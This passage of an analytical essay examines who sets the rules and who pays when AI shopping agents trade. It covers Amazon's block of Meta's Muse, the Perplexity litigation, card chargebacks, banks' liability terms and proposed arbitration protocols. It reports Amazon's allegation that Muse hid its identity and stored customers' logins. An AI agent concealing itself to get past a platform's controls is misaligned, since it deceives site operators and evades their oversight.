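A platform can also block an agent without suing. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported that Amazon had shut out Muse after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Amazon accuses Muse of hiding its identity and apparently storing customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords.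 *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

Amazon evidently managed to recognise Muse without a label, though its earlier attempts to block Comet had failed. Unless agents sign their requests, Amazon's ability to exclude them depends partly on a technical contest whose winner could change from month to month.

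Amazon's amended complaint against Perplexity also relies on contract law, according to Constantin. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling depended heavily on a description of how the Assistant works, so new evidence on that point could reopen questions that seemed settled.

### Who should set the entry rule

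Amazon's best argument is that customers can consent only for themselves. A malfunctioning or hijacked agent could also harm sellers, other shoppers and the site itself. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), Amazon said site owners were "entitled, and best positioned" to guard against rogue agents. It also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The field studies give Amazon's position some support, since the shared resources that lasted nearly always had clear rules about who could use them. But the users of most of those resources also had a say in the rules, which Amazon's customers do not.

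On the other side, customers already have a right to enter the shop, and shops do not normally choose their customers' browsers. Amazon also has a financial reason to refuse agents, unrelated to safety. PPC Land's *Why Amazon’s $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* explains that Amazon's advertising income depends on people seeing advertisements while they browse. An agent that ignores the advertisements may serve the customer well and still cost Amazon money. The judges thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

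Goldman sees a risk that ordinary people may unknowingly break some conditions on entry if every site can make them legally binding. He also sees a risk in denying sites that power, because they would lose a defence against hostile traffic. He expects site owners to claim more power than they need in any case.

Amazon's security argument justifies requiring agents to identify themselves, limiting how fast they order and suspending those that cause harm, but not excluding an agent for skipping advertisements. A label makes it equally easy to exclude an agent for either reason, so a developer that fears exclusion for skipping advertisements has a reason to resist even a sensible labelling rule. Perplexity would have less excuse for refusing to label its agent if Amazon had to give reasons for excluding an agent and somebody independent could review them. A small marketplace with many competitors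 could reasonably remain free to exclude agents as it chooses, since its customers can take their agents elsewhere.

### A slow answer for one region

The appeal ruling came nine months after the lawsuit, which is fast for a court. The Raymond Basin case took seven years, but the groundwater changed little in that time, whereas AI agents changed substantially during the Amazon case. Moltbook appeared before the ruling, and Meta launched Muse within weeks of it. An agent making 5,000 deals a day would have made nearly 1.4 million before the judges decided whose access it was using. Even then, they had decided only whether to keep a temporary ban.

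The decision in March had more effect during those months. The appeals court suspended Chesney's order after about a week, so Perplexity knew it could keep operating until the appeal was over. If the order had stood, Perplexity would have had to keep its agent off Amazon for almost five months under a ban that the court later found unjustified. Courts may never work as fast as agents, but they can quickly decide what applies while a case is pending. That temporary decision may be the only one that matters for a product that changes every few months.

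The ruling binds federal courts in nine western states and two Pacific territories. Courts elsewhere in the United States can disagree with it, and a court in England or Portugal need not consider it. The same agent could therefore be lawful in California and unlawful somewhere else. Within its region, the Ninth Circuit acted as a common arbiter on one question, because it could overrule Chesney and both companies had to obey. It has not yet decided the contract and tort claims.

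The 1961 article on Los Angeles praised judges for taking one case at a time and letting the parties define the issues. This approach suited a dispute over a particular basin, but it works less well when the next agent may have a different design and many of the people affected are not parties. SCC Online lists groups representing retailers, airlines, news publishers and civil-liberties campaigners among those who filed briefs, so some outside interests could present their views to the court. Individual shoppers and small sellers had to rely on one of these groups sharing their concerns.

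Perplexity's opening brief on appeal ran to 96 pages. A repairer in Porto could not afford a similar brief if a marketplace closed his account because it suspected him of using a forbidden agent. He would have to rely on the marketplace's complaints desk, or on a private arbitrator if its terms provided for one.

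## Payment rules and arbitration for disputes over agents' deals

Marketplaces, banks and card networks settle most disputes over small purchases, under contracts that buyers and sellers accepted beforehand. The buyer in Leeds who received the wrong sewing-machine motor can try several of these options before going to court.

| Venue | Who decides | Usual time | Cost to the buyer | How the decision takes effect |
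|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the sale | The buyer alone | 14 days after delivery to cancel | Usually return postage | The seller owes a refund, but may not send it |
| The marketplace's complaints desk | Staff or software | Days to a few weeks | Nothing | The marketplace pays from money it holds or deducts it from the seller's later sales |
| A card dispute | The buyer's bank, then the card network if the two banks disagree | Weeks to several months | Nothing | The banks move the money |
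| Private arbitration | An arbitrator both sides agreed to | A month or more | Often more than the motor | A court can enforce the award |

Cancelling is the simplest option because nobody has to work out whether the request, the agent or the listing was at fault. British and EU consumer laws generally let someone who buys online from a business cancel within 14 days for any reason. But the rule assumes that people return things only occasionally, and an agent that ordered ten motors to see which one fitted would leave the repairer in Porto with nine returns.

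### How a card payment is reversed

A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the buyer's bank with the bank that handles the seller's card payments. Both banks have agreed to the network's rules, which allow a payment reversal known as a chargeback.

1. The buyer complains to her bank, usually within about four months.
2. If the complaint fits one of the network's permitted reasons, her bank claims the money back from the seller's bank, which takes it from the seller along with a fee.
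3. The seller accepts the loss or sends evidence, typically within a few weeks.
4. If the banks still disagree, either can ask the network to decide. The losing bank pays a fee of several hundred dollars.

The network is a common arbiter for the £48, because neither bank can refuse its decision. If the marketplace sides with the seller and the bank with the buyer, the bank's decision normally determines who gets the money. In practice the network will never hear the case, because its fee is many times the price of the motor and one of the banks will give up first. The outcome covers only the payment, so the seller could still sue for the price and the marketplace could still close the buyer's account.

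If her bank turns her down, she can complain to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to consumers. It can order the bank to pay her but has no power over the seller.

### When the agent made the mistake

A buyer can win a card dispute if the goods do not match the seller's description. For example, a buyer's agent might order a motor that does not fit her machine. She has a good case if the listing wrongly said it would fit, but probably not if the agent misread an accurate listing, because the motor is what the seller advertised and she let the agent use her card.

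In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) describes an agent that books a family holiday within budget but chooses the wrong weekend and a hotel far from the beach. The customer authorised every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman, who founded an AI company, points out that existing dispute processes do not clearly establish who should bear this kind of loss. For now, customers of OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, must approve each purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval every time does little more than speed up checkout.

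A bank handling a dispute may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Bankers discussed this problem at a November conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Card companies are starting to record more. According to a comparison on the website of the Legal Context Protocol, a project to attach legal terms to agents' deals, Visa's and Mastercard's agent programmes verify the agent and record the consumer's authorisation, including spending limits and how much the consumer has delegated. The programmes leave the seller's terms and dispute resolution to others. The project has an interest in pointing out this gap because it offers to fill it.

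American Express's programme records the cardholder's intent and preferred merchants as well as spending limits. The company is also extending its purchase protection to transactions by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*.

Better records would help show whether the buyer in Leeds had asked for the right motor, but they would not justify taking £48 from a repairer who sent exactly what he had advertised. Chargebacks are the fastest venue with real power, but they only move money between a buyer and a seller. They cannot make the company that runs the agent pay, even though it may be most to blame.

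Wagman suggests assigning losses in advance to whoever could prevent them most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they introduced chips. They made whichever party had not adopted the technology liable for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave that party a strong reason to upgrade. If an agent misreads a listing, its developer could often prevent the loss most cheaply, because it can correct the same mistake for all its customers at once. If the buyer's request was vague, the buyer might be able to prevent the loss more cheaply than the developer.

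### Rising penalties for merchants

Card networks also use graduated sanctions. Under Mastercard's schedule in force in 2025, a merchant reached the threshold in any month when it had at least 100 chargebacks and they came to at least 1.5% of the previous month's transactions. Mastercard fined the merchant's bank, which normally passed the fines on to the merchant.

| Months over the line | Fine per month |
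|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 to 3 | $1,000 |
| 4 to 6 | $5,000 |
| 7 to 11 | $25,000 |
| 12 to 18 | $50,000 |
| 19 or more | $100,000 |

A merchant that stayed over the limit for 18 months would owe a total of $492,000. Most of the fines doubled for merchants with at least 300 chargebacks and a rate of 3%. The fines ended after a merchant spent three months in a row under the limit. Visa counts fraud reports together with disputes. Under rules it announced in 2025, Visa sets the limit at 1.5% in North America and Europe from April 2026, for merchants with at least 1,500 such cases in a month, and charges $8 a case.

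Mastercard's scale starts with a month's grace and rises with repetition, much as Ostrom's principle recommends. Under Mastercard's system, a bank that drops a merchant for excessive chargebacks also adds it to a list that other banks check before they accept a new customer. The entry includes the owners' names and lasts five years, so the owners can't easily escape it by starting another company. The judge in the law merchant model kept a similar record, but permanently.

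However, these programmes penalise only sellers. Suppose a faulty shopping agent orders the wrong part 150 times in a month from a merchant that makes 10,000 sales. If every affected customer wins a dispute, the merchant reaches Mastercard's 1.5% threshold, even if all its listings were accurate. The agent's developer faces no comparable escalating penalties. Because the networks' new programmes identify agents, the networks could count disputes by agent as well as by merchant, and warn or suspend an agent whose orders keep going wrong.

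The repairer in Porto is too small to reach either threshold on his own. If the marketplace takes the card payments, its rate is calculated across all its sellers, so a dishonest one can go unnoticed among thousands of honest ones. The marketplace then has to find that seller itself, and the network's fines give it a reason to try.

### What the banks' new terms cover

In autumn 2026, American banks tried to keep outside AI agents out of customers' accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks had already detected agents in these accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that in October, Citi did not allow outside agents to log in or make transactions, and JPMorgan Chase planned to block them too. Bank of America was limiting their access until it had worked out who would be liable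 for payments an AI authorised.

In November, Citi (2026) added a section on outside agents to its online user agreement. If a customer lets an agent into an account despite Citi's warning, the bank treats everything the agent does there as authorised by the customer. If the customer's login details leak from the agent, Citi also treats anything others do with them as authorised. The bank accepts no duty to investigate, even when the agent's actions contradict the customer's instructions. It can also block the agent without notice. The section does not apply to AI tools that Citi itself provides.

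These terms apply only to agents that use Citi's website or app, and they contain nothing about ordinary card purchases. An American who gave an agent a card number to buy a motor, but not a bank login, could still dispute the payment under the card network's rules.

Other banks reportedly took similar steps. According to a Korean news report, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), PNC's change dates from 18 November, Citizens warned customers by email that they were responsible for everything an AI assistant did, and Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November count AI agents among a customer's representatives. The report is second-hand, so the scope of these terms is less certain than that of Citi's.

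American law partly supports the banks. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from bank accounts, limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days, and the limit rises with delay. But the protection does not cover transfers by someone the customer trusted with access. In an example from Backbase's *AI in banking*, a man hands over his card for a sandwich, gets a Tesla, and cannot ask his bank for the money back. Under the official interpretation that 송 describes, a customer is fully responsible when a trusted person exceeds their authority, until the customer tells the bank to block that person. The interpretation's examples include relatives and colleagues, but no AI agents.

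Citi's rule about an agent's own mistakes therefore matches how the law treats a careless friend. Its rule about leaked login details is much harder to defend, because a thief who steals them from an agent is not someone the customer chose to trust. Federal law also bars banks from using contracts to remove Regulation E's protections, and customers' carelessness does not raise the $50 limit on their liability. A bank could reply that anyone who shares a password with experimental software has accepted this risk, but courts would have to interpret authorisation very broadly to agree.

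No court seems to have ruled on such terms yet, according to 송. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the use of agents to test consumer protection law. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that in December 2026 California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. Federal banking agencies, by contrast, spent the year excluding such agents from their guidance, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

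If customers bear every loss, banks have less reason to look for safer ways to let agents in, though they fairly point out that they cannot inspect an outside company's agent. The security writer Zeltser argues that liability has already pushed banks towards securing their customers' devices four times, and expects the same with AI agents. A bank could, for instance, offer an agent its own login with a daily limit, so that a leak exposed £100 instead of a whole account.

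### Payments that nobody has to reverse

An agent can avoid cards and banks by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. They suit payments of a few cents between programs, for which card fees would be too high. Once the network has confirmed a payment, however, the buyer has no bank that can claim the money back, though the seller can choose to refund it. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, usually at the request of the police or a court, but they do not handle complaints about purchases.

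The buyer's wallet may give her no better protection. *MetaMask Terms of Use*, as summarised by ConductAtlas, makes users of this popular cryptocurrency wallet responsible for whatever an AI agent does with their credentials, including unauthorised transactions. British and EU consumers keep their statutory rights, but those are hard to enforce against a seller nobody can identify.

Sellers have reason to prefer final payments, since chargebacks expose them to buyers who lie. They could offer agents a discount for paying this way, and an agent told to find the lowest price might accept without considering the protection its owner was giving up. A buyer can recover some of that protection by paying into escrow, where software holds the tokens until she approves the goods, but she and the seller would still need somewhere to resolve a disagreement.

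### The Legal Context Protocol

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that provides private judges, wants agents to agree on where disputes will be decided before they trade. It launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company. A seller places a small file at a standard location on its website, and any visiting agent can use the file to find the terms of sale. The protocol has four levels, all optional.

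| Level | What the seller or agent adds | What it could prove about the motor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | A link to the terms; an agent that goes ahead is taken to consent | Where the terms were |
| 2. Provable | A hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document | Exactly which terms applied that day |
| 3. Signed | A digital signature accepting those terms | That the holder of a particular key accepted them |
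| 4. Integrated | Links to services such as arbitration, escrow or returns | Where to take a complaint |

Level 2 would prevent one common kind of argument, in which a seller changes the returns policy and denies having done so. But the Leeds dispute is about what the buyer wanted and what her agent understood. In *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, a podcast episode about the protocol, the American Arbitration Association accepts that the protocol does not solve model mistakes or settle what an agent had authority to do. A Level 3 signature does not settle the question of authority either, since it can show that the agent accepted the terms without showing that its owner had allowed it to.

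The Legal Context Protocol does not enforce anything either. Its *Level 4* page leaves each seller to choose among arbitration, escrow, reputation systems and other methods. When deals are small and numerous, it recommends checking what is delivered against what was promised before or around the time of payment, because a dispute afterwards would cost too much. By that advice, the sale of a £48 motor calls for such a check rather than arbitration.

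There is little sign of real use so far. *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, the launch announcement (reposted by Cejvan, 2026), lists 17 founding contributors, including Google, IBM and the retailer Wayfair, but does not include the number of sellers using the file or disputes resolved with it. Many of the contributors are blockchain companies, and none is a card network. Any website can publish the file cheaply, which should help it spread, but it will matter only if agents read the terms and sometimes refuse them.

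### AI arbitrators and draft standards

The AAA also offers an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that both sides agree to settle on documents alone. The software assesses the evidence and drafts an award, then a human arbitrator checks it and issues the binding decision. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), this cuts the length of a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. That helps a builder waiting to be paid, but the process is still far too slow to restrain a fast agent.

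The human is there partly for legal reasons. American courts enforce arbitration awards under a 1925 law, and Amy Schmitz, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, questions whether they would enforce an award that no human had approved. In January 2026 California's Senate passed a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. In one case, a losing party accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but the court dismissed the challenge for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the issue.

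Human review is not a safeguard if the reviewer approves whatever the software drafts. The AAA requires reviewers to use independent judgement, and it could show that they do by publishing how often they change a draft award.

In *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, Kotecha (2025) proposes automating more of the process. An agent files a claim with a dispute service, the other agent responds, and both submit signed evidence. A panel of AI or human judges then issues an award. If the second agent never responds, the service may rule against it by default. One sample claim is for $5,000 because a service took more than 200 milliseconds to respond. This kind of dispute suits automation because logs can show whether the service was late and the contract can fix the damages. Logs are less useful for establishing whether a motor fits an old sewing machine.

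The proposal was a draft submitted to the IETF. Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts have no official standing. This version expired in April 2026. Its author works for Consulate, the company that runs the first service built on it, so it is closer to a product specification than to an agreed standard. One of its sample panels has two AI judges and one human. If both AI judges ran on the same model, they could make the same mistake and outvote the human.

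### Consent, repeat players and the power of payment firms

An arbitrator has power only over people who agreed to arbitration. An award can be enforced in more countries than a court judgment, because more than 170 countries have signed a treaty under which their courts enforce foreign awards. But English law treats a term that forces a consumer to arbitrate a claim of £5,000 or less as unfair, so a clause in the seller's file would not bind the buyer in Leeds. American companies have much more freedom to impose such clauses. Businesses whose agents trade regularly can agree to arbitration in advance, as the banks in a card network have done. Cheats will not agree, so honest agents should refuse to deal with anyone who has not agreed to a venue or left a deposit.

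Even with consent, arbitration may favour parties that use it often. A large seller might appear before the same arbitration service hundreds of times a year, and it usually chooses the service when it writes its terms. A service that depends on the seller's fees has a reason to keep the seller satisfied. Automation could make this worse, because the seller can learn which wording wins and use it in every case. A model's bias would also affect every case the service hears, rather than only those assigned to one human arbitrator. American courts would offer little help, since they can overturn an award for misconduct or bias but generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning.

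A company that runs shopping agents is also a repeat player. It could track how each arbitration service rules and steer customers away from sellers that use an unfair one. This works as long as the company and its customer want the same outcome, which they may not if the agent caused the problem. Services could also publish their results by type of party and let the loser ask for a human to hear the case from the start. Most small buyers would be better off with a cheap automatic ruling that has these protections than with a fair court, because they will never use the court.

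Concentration of power is a more serious objection. Visa and Mastercard, whose rules helped cut off spammers' income, also decide which disputes a buyer can win, fine merchants, and may increasingly decide which agents can pay. If most agents come to depend on these two networks' credentials, a system meant to have no coordinator could end up with one that nobody chose. Citi's exemption for its own tools could also concentrate power, since customers may prefer the bank's agent simply because it carries less risk.

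The networks do not control what people trade or at what price, so for now they are closer to arbiters than coordinators. They also have competitors, including American Express, bank transfers and stablecoins, but this competition protects large companies better than it protects the repairer in Porto. Moving to stablecoins means giving up chargebacks, and a seller on the banks' shared list of dropped merchants may have no other way to take cards.

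Wagman thinks private standards work well for identity and payments but poorly for liability, because every company writing them would prefer someone else to bear the loss. That is a good reason for legislators to set the basic rule for who pays for an agent's mistakes and let the networks run the dispute process. Legislators could also require the networks to give reasons when they cut off a merchant or an agent, and to allow appeals to someone outside the network.
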